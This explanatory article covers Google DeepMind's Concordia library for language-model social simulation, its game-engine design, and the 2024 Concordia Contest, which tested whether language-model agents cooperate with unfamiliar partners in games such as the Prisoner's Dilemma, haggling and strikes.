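# Joel Z. Leibo on multi-actor generative AI as a game engine and the Concordia Contest

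## Leibo, Concordia and the problem of testing cooperation

Concordia is an open-source software library from Google DeepMind for running simulations in written language. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, play the characters and run the simulated world. Researchers use it to model social behaviour, generate stories and test AI systems. Running a simulation used to require programming, but United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) introduced a free web interface that requires no code.

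Joel Z. Leibo, a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, is a senior author of two works based on the Concordia library. The Concordia Contest, held in late 2024, tested whether language-model agents cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations. A July 2025 paper argues that such simulations should follow the design of video-game engines.

Leibo studied computational neuroscience for his PhD at MIT. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of his Berlin talk, *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), describes his research programme as "reverse engineering human cooperation" to build its principles into societies of machines. Ryan Faulkner, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, writes that he works in the Concordia group "led by Joel Leibo".

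Both papers are joint work, and their claims belong to the groups that wrote them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the contest and lists Leibo last of its eighteen main authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in machine-learning papers. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the engine and also lists him last, of nine. The official contest page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, lists him as one of fourteen organisers. His part goes beyond supervision, since his account published most versions of the software, including the main ones discussed here, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the project's release notes.

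### Attempts and outcomes

Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, Leibo and eight co-authors introduced Concordia in December 2023, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They started from agent-based modelling, in which social scientists program many simple actors, let them interact and observe the collective result. A classic model might have households move whenever too few of their neighbours resemble them. The modeller has to write every rule by hand. An actor that runs on a language model can use the model's common sense and broad everyday knowledge to respond to circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for.

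A character may try anything that a sentence can express, so some other part of the program has to determine what happens as a result.

Concordia takes its solution from tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. In these games, the players say what their characters try to do. Another person, the Game Master, describes the world, speaks for the characters without a player, and decides what happens. In Concordia, the Game Master is part of the simulation. It tracks the state of the world, decides the result of each attempted action, resolves conflicts between actions, and tells the characters what they can perceive.

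One example from the 2023 paper, simplified here, is a phone call from Bob to Alice. The program prompts the language model playing Bob for his next action, and the model writes that Bob calls Alice. This is only an attempt, so nothing has happened in the simulated world yet. The Game Master checks the attempt against the state of the world, including whether Bob has his phone with him and whether Alice's is switched on. If both are true, it records that Alice's phone rings. It then turns this event into observations. Alice learns that her phone is ringing and that the caller is Bob, Bob hears the ringing tone, and a third character across town learns nothing. Each observation goes into the memory of the character who received it. The model playing Alice determines whether she picks up, since the Game Master settles only what the characters do not choose for themselves. Her response becomes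 the next attempt.

A language model acting as referee can make mistakes, and the developers put a good deal of effort into this problem. The release notes for September 2024 include a change to the Game Master's instructions meant to make it equivocate less often about what had happened. Another change that month let designers prevent the quantities in characters' inventories from increasing. This matters in a simulation of trade, where a model that makes arithmetic errors could create goods from nothing. Fixes like the second one use ordinary program code in place of the model's judgement, and designers can combine the two as the simulation requires.

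### Three questions in place of a reward

A character also needs a way to decide what to attempt, given its memories. Many Concordia actors do this by answering three questions in order. The first asks what situation the character is in, the second asks what sort of person the character is, and the third asks how someone of that sort would act in those circumstances. The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people often do what they think is appropriate for someone in their position, with little calculation of what would benefit them most.

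The language model reads the character's relevant memories and answers the first two questions in writing. It also reads those answers when it answers the third, and the third answer guides what the character attempts to do. In one example in the 2023 paper, a group of characters snowed in at a pub have only these questions to act on. The engine paper still uses the question about what kind of person one is to illustrate how an actor works, and cites a longer work by Leibo and others for it, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The file name of the starter notebook that the contest organisers gave to entrants includes the phrase "three key questions".

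This approach differs from reinforcement learning, the method behind much of Leibo's earlier work. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it can expect. For an actor that runs on the three questions, the model writes what a character of that description would plausibly do, and there is no reward to increase. Changing the description from a cautious shopkeeper to a reckless one changes the behaviour, even when the stakes stay the same.

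This is an advantage for a social scientist who wants lifelike conduct, but less obviously so in a competition, because plausible behaviour can harm the person who engages in it. Concordia does allow calculation. In June 2024 its developers added a "rational agent" to the library, which later served as a baseline in the contest, and entrants could also write code that calculated payoffs. The contest scored all agents by outcomes, regardless of how they made decisions.

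### Interests that partly agree

The contest concerned mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in most of ordinary life. These situations fall between pure conflict, such as chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, and pure agreement, such as a rescue where everyone wants only to get the climber down alive.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two traders have agreed on an exchange, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the deal or break it. With numbers chosen for illustration, the first in each pair being Ann's payoff and the second Ben's, the possibilities are these:

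| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both traders prefer 3 each to 1 each, so they partly want the same thing. But Ann does better by breaking the deal whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if he breaks it. The same is true for Ben. If both reason this way, they get 1 each.

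An actor that decides by working out what a person like Ann does in a situation like this might keep the deal, because Ann is an honest trader dealing with an old acquaintance. Both get 3 if Ben's actor reasons similarly, but Ann gets nothing if it cheats. Whether this kind of honesty succeeds depends on the other party, so an agent that cooperates well has to find out who it is dealing with, by talking or by watching what the other party does over several rounds.

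Small changes in the payoffs change the game. If the payoff when both break the deal falls from 1 to −1, Ann's best response to a cheat is to keep her side, because 0 beats −1. Game theorists call this game Chicken. If that payoff stays at 1 but the reward for cheating an honest partner falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where each trader does best to do whatever the other does. Smith and colleagues put all three games into one of their test settings, a simulated reality show, where neither always keeping deals nor always breaking them is the best response in every game.

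### Strangers as the test

Measuring how well a group of agents performs after practising together can overstate their skill at cooperation, because the agents adapt to each other. A fleet of self-driving cars trained only with each other might settle on a private rule about who yields at a junction, and score very well until it met a human driver. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers who do not test for such adaptation risk fooling themselves, because apparent progress may be agents fitting ever more closely to one another's behaviour.

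Leibo and his colleagues built the Melting Pot test suite to deal with this problem, and the contest takes its basic method from it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented the suite for reinforcement-learning agents, which move about in small game worlds and collect rewards. In one world, Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries. The berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning the river earns nothing, so every player would like someone else to do it.

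The suite separates the substrate, which is the rules and physical setting, from the background population, which is the other players. A substrate with a particular background population makes a scenario. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population, and the agents under test, called focal agents, cannot learn during the test. Performing well without any such practice is called zero-shot generalization.

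The self-driving cars are an example from the Melting Pot paper. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a handful among thousands of human drivers or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has some scenarios in which focal agents outnumber the strangers and others in which the strangers outnumber them. The first kind usually tests whether a cooperative group can withstand a few unfamiliar members. In the second, a newcomer often has to notice the local conventions and fit in. Another test has no strangers, and every player is a copy of the same agent, in the spirit of the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

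The main score is the average reward of the focal agents. With *m* of them, it is (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / *m*, where each R is one focal agent's expected total reward. Because this score excludes the background population's rewards, an agent could score well by taking advantage of that population. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the background population's average reward as a secondary measure.

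Much of the method's appeal is that new tests take little work to create. Building a new test world takes about as much engineering as building a computer game, but researchers can turn an existing world into a new test by changing the co-players. The first version had more than 80 scenarios, with between two and sixteen players in each game. Perhaps surprisingly, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar social situations than agents trained to maximise their own, presumably because training among perfect team players taught them little about how to deal with other kinds of players.

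The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI, organised a Melting Pot contest with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of the contest's data, explains that the organisers scaled scores so that 0 matched the worst baseline agent and 1 the best. The Concordia Contest was its successor. According to NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers changed the subject because they expected people to rely more and more on personal language-model agents, which would have to deal with each other and with other people's agents.

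Moving to language let the contest organisers ask for a single agent and put it into all their scenarios. A Melting Pot agent trained for one substrate cannot simply enter another, because what it sees and can do may be different there. Every Concordia setting consists of text, so an agent that can haggle over fruit can at least take part in a meeting about a strike. The 2021 suite also left out almost all communication between agents, a large omission in a study of cooperation, since people make and enforce most of their bargains by talking.

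Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners in a setting they already know. The Concordia Contest also used unfamiliar partners, but it changed the setting to some degree as well. Its final tests moved the action to other times and places and varied the number of players. They drew on the same five kinds of social problem that entrants had practised on, so the settings were new more in their details than in their structure.

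### Which came first

The contest and the engine paper concern different versions of the Concordia library. They are easy to confuse because they also share several authors, and both publications date from 2025.

The Cooperative AI Foundation published the first timetable, which gave entrants from 18 September to 31 October 2024 to develop their agents. Smith and colleagues give the period as 15 September to 15 November, with final submissions due on 19 November, so the organisers seem to have extended the deadline. They announced the winners at the conference on 15 December, according to NeurIPS's *Winner Announcement*. The contest report lists Concordia 1.8.9 as its software, which came out on 25 November 2024 with updated scripts for the final evaluation.

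Version 2.0.0 followed on 4 July 2025. The engine paper, which explains the reasoning behind the new design, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 10 July. The contest report appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025 and reached arXiv in December 2025, a year after the contest ended.

The later publication thus describes the earlier software. In the contest version, designers already assembled the characters from interchangeable parts, but the Game Master was still a special piece of the program. Version 2.0.0 made the Game Master the same kind of entity as the characters. The contest results are not evidence for or against that change.

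## How Concordia works as a game engine

A game engine is the software that keeps track of the objects in a video game's world and runs the loop that updates them. A studio that uses an engine such as Unity can start on its characters and levels without writing that software itself. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a library for simulations with language models should work the same way, and they present version 2 of Concordia as an example.

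Concordia's design has four main terms. An *entity* is a named container that does nothing on its own. A *component* is a reusable module that gives an entity one feature, such as a memory or a way of planning. A *prefab* is a ready-made set of components that users can copy and adjust, for example to make a haggling trader. The *engine*, in the narrow sense, is the loop that prompts entities to observe and act. Google DeepMind's *A library for generative social simulation* explains that the Game Master, rather than the loop, determines the result of each action.

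### Parts instead of a family tree

Programmers have traditionally created variations on a character through inheritance. They write a class, a template for one kind of object, and then write further classes that inherit everything in the first and add to it. For example, a HagglingTrader class might inherit from Trader, and ForgetfulHagglingTrader from HagglingTrader. If the simulation then needs a forgetful judge, there is no good class to inherit the forgetfulness from, so the programmer has to copy the code or reorganize the classes. Any change to Trader may also break the classes that inherit from it.

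A designer can make a trader or a judge forgetful by giving it a memory component that keeps less. Entities can also be organizations, such as a court or a company with an accounting ledger among its components. Each component can contain ordinary Python code, calls to a language model, or both.

### The Game Master becomes an entity

Google DeepMind (2026) lists "Game masters are now entities" first in its release notes for version 2.0.0. A designer can now build a Game Master in the same way as the players, and replace it without changing them. The change is a little smaller than it sounds, because Game Masters in the contest version already accepted add-on components, and Ecosyste.ms records several from 2024.

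This makes quite different Game Masters possible. The no-code builder from United Nations University offers fifteen Game Master prefabs, including one for trading, one for conducting interviews and one for enforcing the protocol of a psychology experiment. A simulation can also switch Game Masters partway through.

Because characters and the Game Master share components, a flaw in one component can affect both. Concordia's memory component, for example, used to discard duplicates. A character can probably do without a second copy of the same memory, but a Game Master in a repeated game needs a record of both moves when a player makes the same move twice. Without the second copy, the Game Master could resolve the round from out-of-date information. Google DeepMind fixed this in February 2026 by adding an option to keep duplicates and turning it on for the standard Game Master.

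### One step at a market stall

This invented example follows the order of events that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe. Mara sells honey at a market. Each jar cost her £4, and she is asking £8. Tomas, who buys from her most weeks, offers £5.

Mara's entity has three *context components*, which supply information. One is a memory, one is a stock count in ordinary code, and one sends the language model the question "What kind of person am I?" The entity also has one *acting component*, which determines what Mara does. An entity can have many context components but only one acting component.

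1. The engine obtains from the Game Master a description of what Mara perceives, which is that Tomas offers £5 for a jar. It then calls *observe* on her entity.
2. This runs a function named *preobserve* on her components, and the memory stores the offer. A second function, *postobserve*, then gives the components a chance to do any follow-up work.
3. The engine calls *act* and passes on a request from the Game Master: how does Mara respond? This runs *preact* on all the context components. The memory returns that Tomas is a regular, the stock count returns nine jars at £4 each, and the third component returns the model's answer, that Mara is a patient trader who looks after her regulars.
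4. The acting component combines all this into a single prompt. The model writes that Mara accepts the £5.
5. The engine's call ends with *postact*, which runs on every component. The memory stores what Mara has just tried to do.

Mara's acceptance, like Bob's phone call, is only an attempt until the Game Master has resolved it.

A different acting component could calculate expected profit. Accepting £5 earns Mara £1. If the new component assumes an even chance that Tomas would pay £7, and no sale otherwise, asking for £7 has an expected profit of half of £3, or £1.50. So Mara refuses the offer and asks for £7. The context components return the same text as before, and only the component that turns that text into an action has changed.

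Researchers can use swaps like this to find out why an agent fails. If it negotiates badly, they can replace its planning component and try again. They would need to run each version many times because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer might not be due to the swap.

Each entity can take at most one action per step. This is less restrictive than it seems, because a step can represent a second or a year.

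### Turns, sealed bids and social media

The engine determines which characters act and when. A sequential engine has them take turns, which suits conversation. The order can be fixed in advance, or the Game Master can choose who goes next. A simultaneous engine has all characters act in the same step, which suits a sealed-bid auction, where nobody should see another bid before making their own. An asynchronous engine lets characters act whenever they like, as people do on social media.

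The July 2025 paper describes sequential, simultaneous and asynchronous engines as supported, but Google DeepMind's release notes for version 2.0.0 list only the first two. The asynchronous engine appears in version 2.4.0, dated 6 March 2026, along with a forum component for simulating social media. Anyone who installed Concordia in the summer of 2025 would probably have had to write an asynchronous engine themselves.

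A language model that chooses the next speaker can name somebody who isn't in the simulation, which could crash the sequential engine until version 2.4.0 added a check. When characters act at the same time, the program has to stop their changes from interfering with each other. The Game Master does this in the asynchronous engine.

### Building without new code

Vezhnevets and colleagues want to separate the work of engineers from that of designers. Engineers write and test components. Designers choose components, adjust their settings and write the scenario, often without any new component code. For example, a designer might want to see how a character would behave with a poorer memory and a stronger sense of social obligation. If an engineer has already written a component for social norms with an adjustable strength, the designer only has to change two settings. Vezhnevets and colleagues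 think this separation helps even when one person does both jobs.

This is plausible, and the pattern is well established in video games, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the design with an alternative. Such an experiment could ask programmers to build and then modify the same scenario in Concordia 1.8, Concordia 2 and a rival library, and record their time and mistakes. Without one, the case rests on the analogy with games and the authors' experience with their own software.

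United Nations University, which made the no-code builder, provides some outside evidence of how much code Concordia scenarios require. According to its *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals*, a simple scenario with four agents takes about 350 lines of Python, a medium one with seven agents takes 1,000 to 1,300, and complex ones can take 2,000 to 7,000. The builder's documentation gives higher figures for small scenarios, with 1,100 to 1,300 lines for standard examples that have two to four agents. The two pages probably count different examples or different files, and the university has a reason to stress how much code its tool saves.

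Either way, designers were writing a lot of code. This doesn't quite contradict the paper's claim that they could work "without writing new component-level code", because the line counts include descriptions of places, lists of memories and the code that connects existing components. Designers could avoid writing new components and still have to write a thousand lines of Python, so the claim is much weaker than saying they could work "without programming".

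The builder hides the remaining code by replacing each stage with a form, and its developers adapted five of Google DeepMind's own examples to run without any Python. This is roughly what a modular design should allow, since a menu of prefabs is only possible if the prefabs are interchangeable. But the forms themselves had to be engineered, and United Nations University notes that the release also includes two small patches to Concordia's Game Master. None of this shows whether a newcomer can build a good simulation with the tool.

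### Three aims for one engine

People build simulated worlds for different reasons, which Vezhnevets and colleagues classify using a theory from tabletop role-playing games. Game designer Ron Edwards presented the theory in "System Does Matter", an essay dated July 1999 on The Forge, a website for independent role-playing games. He distinguished players who want a fair contest, players who want a good story, and players who want a consistent world that runs by its own rules, and used the distinction to classify game systems. Vezhnevets and colleagues apply it instead to the goals of a simulation's users, and rename two of the three categories.

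An *Evaluationist* wants to compare AI systems, which requires standard scenarios, clear scores and reproducible conditions. The Concordia Contest is the paper's example. A *Dramatist* wants a compelling story, so rich characters and tension matter more than equal treatment. For example, the Game Master might tell the villain, but not the hero, what will happen in the third act. A *Simulationist* wants to model how real people or institutions behave, which requires realistic cause and effect and, where possible, a basis in data.

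These aims can conflict. Suppose the Game Master reveals, halfway through a day at the market, that Mara's main competitor is her lost brother. This improves the story, but if it happens in only one of two runs, they no longer give a fair comparison between two trading agents, and an economist studying how stallholders set prices learns very little. Edwards thought that a good system should pick one outlook and have no rules for the other two, and the authors agree when it comes to a single scenario.

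They think an engine is different because it is not itself a game. Unity can run a puzzle game or a shooter, though a product that tried to be both would likely fail. In Concordia, the aim depends mostly on which components the designer gives the Game Master and the actors, and the underlying loop can stay the same. The builder's templates offer some support for this, since they include a Prisoner's Dilemma, a workplace drama with a theft and a detective, and a study of vaccine hesitancy, all on Concordia. So one library can host all three kinds of project, but the paper offers no data on whether it serves each of them as well as a specialised tool would.

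Simulations can also produce synthetic data, meaning artificial text for training other AI systems. The authors considered making this a fourth aim but decided against it because training data always has some further purpose. Transcripts from the honey stall could teach a model to write lively quarrels, which calls for a Dramatist's design, or teach it how sellers respond to a shortage, which calls for a Simulationist's. A set of balanced test cases for comparing models would need an Evaluationist's design. This classification seems right to me, though little else in the design of the engine depends on it.

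### Simulated people as evidence

The Simulationist's aim is the hardest of the three to meet. Lifelike characters can still behave differently from real people, even though Concordia's actors may well be more lifelike than the simple reward-maximisers of older models. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of the field, found that researchers had not dealt adequately with validation, which means checking a model against reality. It also warned that language models may make the problem worse, because it is hard to see why they produce what they do.

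A model can also fail before anyone compares it with reality, if its results depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's deal. Every agent received a description of itself as a strategic player out to maximise its payoff. The description was a paragraph of prose in some runs and a bulleted list with the same meaning in others.

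With OpenAI's gpt-5.2, agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose. Changing the format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points in claude-haiku-4-5, 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and only 1 in deepseek-v3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game made little difference. This pattern would be hard to guess in advance, so the authors want researchers to test such choices on several models. They accept the objection that every research method is sensitive to something, but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for it.

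The result matters for Concordia because its components pass information to the acting component as text. Two engineers could write components that convey the same meaning in different layouts and get simulated societies that behave differently.

Leibo and several of his co-authors on the engine paper also worked on *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which shows what the modular design can do and how much adjustment it may need. The study builds three psychological theories as sets of Concordia components. In Leon Festinger's theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and change something to relieve it. Elliot Aronson's version limits this to conflicts that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Festinger and Aronson actors share most of their components but differ in the one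 that checks for conflict. In Daryl Bem's theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, with no need for inner conflict, and the Bem actor uses the three questions from the 2023 design.

In one experiment, actors rated some products, chose one of two to take home, and rated them again. After a hard choice between two products they had rated about equally, people in the original study raised their rating of the chosen one by 0.86 points on average. The Festinger actor raised it by 1.18, the Aronson actor by 1.55, the Bem actor by 1.45, and an actor with no theory by 0.20. After an easy choice, people raised their rating by 0.47, while the Bem actor lowered its rating by 0.5. The theories' components clearly changed the actors' behaviour, and the main effect was in the same direction as in people, but the sizes did not match well.

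Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulation until the three actors reproduced the known effects. At first, for example, every actor began the day in the same café, which upset some of the characters before the experiment started, so the researchers gave each one a more suitable place. They regard this tuning as part of the method because it reveals conditions that the original theories left unstated. Tuning is reasonable for that purpose, but once researchers have tuned a model to match a result, the match is weak evidence that the model is correct. Some of the difference between the hard and easy choices may also come from the prompts, since only the prompt for the hard choice included a sentence about the actor deliberating over a "dilemma".

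In the engine paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues come closest to answering such worries when they distinguish prediction from simulation. Prediction aims at accurate forecasts, whether or not anyone understands the underlying process, while simulation aims to reproduce that process so that researchers can explore what would happen if something were different. They say that a successful simulation should ideally predict well too, but that understanding is often the main goal.

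This helps a researcher who only wants ideas to test on real people, but it doesn't help much with explanations. If a bulleted list can make cooperative agents cheat, the process inside the simulation may not be the social process the researcher had in mind. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for modest checks on exploratory work, stronger checks on claims about mechanisms, and the strongest on policy advice.

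United Nations University recommends its builder for policy work, among other uses, as a way to test interventions before trying them on the public. Concordia's interchangeable parts should make the necessary checks easier to run. The builder can already repeat a simulation automatically while varying the number of steps and the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. According to the university's documentation, it varies only those two settings, so a user who wanted to check the wording of the characters' descriptions would have to change it by hand.

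## How the contest measured cooperation

The organisers of the Concordia Contest mainly wanted to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. They also wanted to learn which agent designs cooperate better, according to *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the event. The foundation ran the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London.

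The organizers offered $10,000 in prizes, another $10,000 in travel grants, and an invitation for the best entrants to co-author the report. The Cooperative AI Foundation also advertised $50,000 in computing credits for people from under-resourced and underrepresented groups. A weekend hackathon in early September, with $2,000 in prizes, gave newcomers a chance to try Concordia first, according to an announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024). In total, 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

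The contest was meant to attract newcomers, so it had to be cheap to enter. This helps explain some features of the test, such as the small language model that every agent used.

### Cooperative intelligence

On its contest page, the Cooperative AI Foundation calls an agent cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while improving social welfare, with many kinds of partner and in many environments. Smith and colleagues base a similar definition on that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith and colleagues add a wide range of co-players and count only goals that represent mutual gains.

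Suppose a merchant paid 1 coin for a basket of apples, and a customer would pay up to 5. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains add up to 4 coins. At 3 coins, each gains 2. At 4.90, the merchant gains 3.90 and the customer 0.10, but both are still better off. Neither definition specifies how the two should divide the 4 coins, which causes some trouble when the contest scores only the merchant.

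### Residents and visitors

Smith and colleagues write a scenario as G = (E, ρ, m), where E is the substrate, ρ (rho) is the background players' strategy, and m is the mode, either resident or visitor. The focal agent, which is the agent under test, has strategy π and scores s(G, π) in the scenario.

The substrate specifies the possible states of the world, what each player can observe and do, and how likely each result is given everyone's actions. It includes no rewards, so the organisers have to define success separately.

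With five players, resident mode might put four copies of the focal agent with one background player. The scenario tests whether the group can keep cooperating if the background player cooperates, or whether the four copies can keep cooperating with each other if it cheats. In visitor mode, one focal agent joins four background players who already share a convention, such as always supporting whoever spoke first at a meeting. The newcomer does best to follow it, even if its own habits would have worked just as well among its copies.

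The two modes come from evolutionary game theory, where biologists ask whether a population that follows one strategy can resist a few mutants that follow another. Smith and colleagues want a cooperative agent to resist uncooperative strategies, keep cooperation stable where possible, and change its behavior only for a better form of cooperation.

Resident mode has a loophole, because an agent that recognises its own copies can cooperate with them and still be bad at cooperating with strangers. At least one team tried to exploit this with a mechanism to detect copies. Visitor mode checks for this because the agent has no copies there.

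The organisers based the background strategies on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating only if others do. Ecosyste.ms lists a "paranoid" agent and "puppet" agents that can give fixed responses among the characters added to the software in September 2024. Puppets are useful in tests because their behaviour doesn't change from one run to the next.

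### Five social problems

All scenarios came from five substrates. Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require, so the results could not influence the tags.

| Substrate | What happens | Tagged abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Contestants talk, then commit to a move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
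| **Pub Coordination** | Friends choose a pub for the evening, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| **Haggling** | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Workers whose boss has cut their wages decide each day whether to strike | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
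| **State Formation** | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Pub Coordination is the gentlest of the five. Everyone wants company but prefers different pubs, and a player who hasn't heard that a pub is closed may lead friends there. State Formation is more complicated because an elder has to reach an agreement with the other village and also persuade influential people at home to support it. An elder who promises the other village too much may get no contributions from home.

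Each character also had its own life history, personality and social position. Entrants did not know these in advance, so they had to write one agent that could play any of the characters. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls, the philosopher who asked what rules people would choose for society if they didn't know their own place in it.

### Why anyone would break a strike

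In Labor Collective Action, a choice that is sensible for each person can be bad for everyone. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a boss has cut five workers' wages to £3 a day. A worker who strikes earns no wage that day. If at least three strike, the boss gives in and pays all five a £4 bonus, including anyone who stayed at work.

One of the five is Rosa. Her income for the day depends on how many of the other four strike:

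| Others on strike | Rosa strikes | Rosa works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | £0 | £3 |
| 2 | £4 | £3 |
| 3 or 4 | £4 | £7 |

If three or four others strike, Rosa gets the bonus either way, and she also keeps her wage if she works. If one or none of the others strike, the strike fails whatever she does, and joining it costs her a day's pay. Her choice decides the outcome only if exactly two others strike, and then she gains £1 by joining them. Unless she thinks this is likely, she does better to work. If all five reason this way, they get £3 each, but they would have got £4 each if they had all gone on strike.

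Talking can help, since an agent might convince a hesitant colleague that the strike depends on her, or pressure one who keeps collecting wages while others go unpaid.

The strike in the contest lasts several days, so workers can also respond to what others did. Suppose Rosa's colleagues strike every day until somebody works, and then go back to work for good. Over five days, Rosa earns £20 if she always strikes. If she works from the start, she earns £7 on the first day and £3 on each of the other four, a total of £19. Cooperation now pays slightly better than cheating from the first day. But she could earn £23 by striking for four days and working on the fifth, when her colleagues have no time left to respond. Whether a selfish worker cooperates therefore depends on details such as the length of the game and whether the players know when it ends.

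### One small model for everyone

Entrants submitted only scaffolding, the code around a language model that manages memory, prompts and calculation. Smith and colleagues write an agent as π = LLM(f(o)), where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding that turns the observation into a prompt, and the LLM generates the action the agent attempts. An agent can call the model more than once before it acts. In Haggling, for example, the scaffolding could calculate the lowest acceptable price in ordinary code, use the model to infer what the buyer seems to want, and put both results into a final prompt.

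Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The organisers compared it with Llama and Mistral models and found that it gave the best performance for its cost. Using a single model prevented richer teams from buying an advantage and made the results easier to interpret, since one agent could not beat another just by running on a better model. However, a design that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and a small model may fail to follow a clever design that a large one could use.

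The rules also limited how many times an agent could call the model per step. The limit kept the cost of the evaluation predictable, and the organisers compared it to putting all agents in the same weight category. Ecosyste.ms records a tool, added on 20 September 2024, that replaces the model with one that does nothing once an agent has used up its calls. During the evaluation, agents could not use outside databases or other services.

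The shared conditions were less consistent than the rules suggest. In a survey after the contest, some entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their comparisons with earlier results.

### From practice to the final

During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and receive an automatic score. A public leaderboard showed their standings but did not count towards the final result. CBMM says this phase started on 10 September, earlier than the dates in the contest report and the foundation's timetable. The foundation's date, 18 September, best matches the software's release history, because Ecosyste.ms lists the first release of the contest scenarios between versions dated 17 and 20 September.

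The software kept changing during development. The developers added State Formation to the library only on 19 October, so teams had less time with it than with the other four substrates. On 13 November, two days before development ended according to the report's dates, the developers fixed a bug in the payoff code that had prevented some players from seeing the outcome of certain steps. The bug could have hurt agents that relied on watching what others did, and their designers might have blamed their own work.

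The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-back scenarios with new background players, times, places and numbers of players. The best agents went on to a cross-play round, in which different teams' agents played together. Smith and colleagues refer to both a "top five" and a "top six". Five submissions probably qualified and the organisers added their own baseline, the rational agent, since the results list exactly these six.

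The organisers ranked agents using Elo ratings, a system from chess. An agent gains points when it does better than another and loses points when it does worse. In the standard formula, the chance that agent A beats agent B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. An agent 100 points ahead should therefore win about 64% of comparisons. The organisers chose this method because random settings made raw scores hard to compare. For example, a merchant who happens to get generous customers can earn more than an equally skilled merchant who doesn't.

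Elo ratings show only how agents performed relative to one another, so one agent would still rank first even if all of them were bad at cooperating.

### Cooperation or personal gain

The report describes two ways to score an agent, which don't always give the same result. In its account of the protocol, the score depends on the proportion of players who cooperate jointly. Counting cooperators avoids having to decide whether a pound is worth more to Rosa than to her boss. But according to the report's appendix, a reward model based on a language model scored each agent on its own results. The contest page likewise said that agents would be ranked by average returns, meaning what they themselves gained.

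Smith and colleagues design scenarios to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent does well for itself if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. Its personal return is then a fair measure of its cooperation. They call the protocol an ideal standard, though, and acknowledge that a real contest has to compromise. They also accept that agents had short-term reasons to defect, and write that defecting "typically" led to worse results for the individual.

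The strike shows how the proportion of cooperators can conflict with a worker's personal return. If all five workers strike on a single day, the proportion is 100% and Rosa gets £4. If she works while the other four strike, the proportion falls to 80% but she gets £7. Repeating the game reduces this conflict, except on the last day.

Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this problem. For part of their analysis, Smith and colleagues rescale each score to between 0 and 1 using (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores possible in that scenario. In the one-day strike these are £0 and £7, so Rosa gets 4/7, or about 0.57, if she joins a unanimous strike and 1 if she leaves the striking to the others. The contest's own payoffs may avoid this, but a middling score on such a scale need not mean that an agent failed to cooperate.

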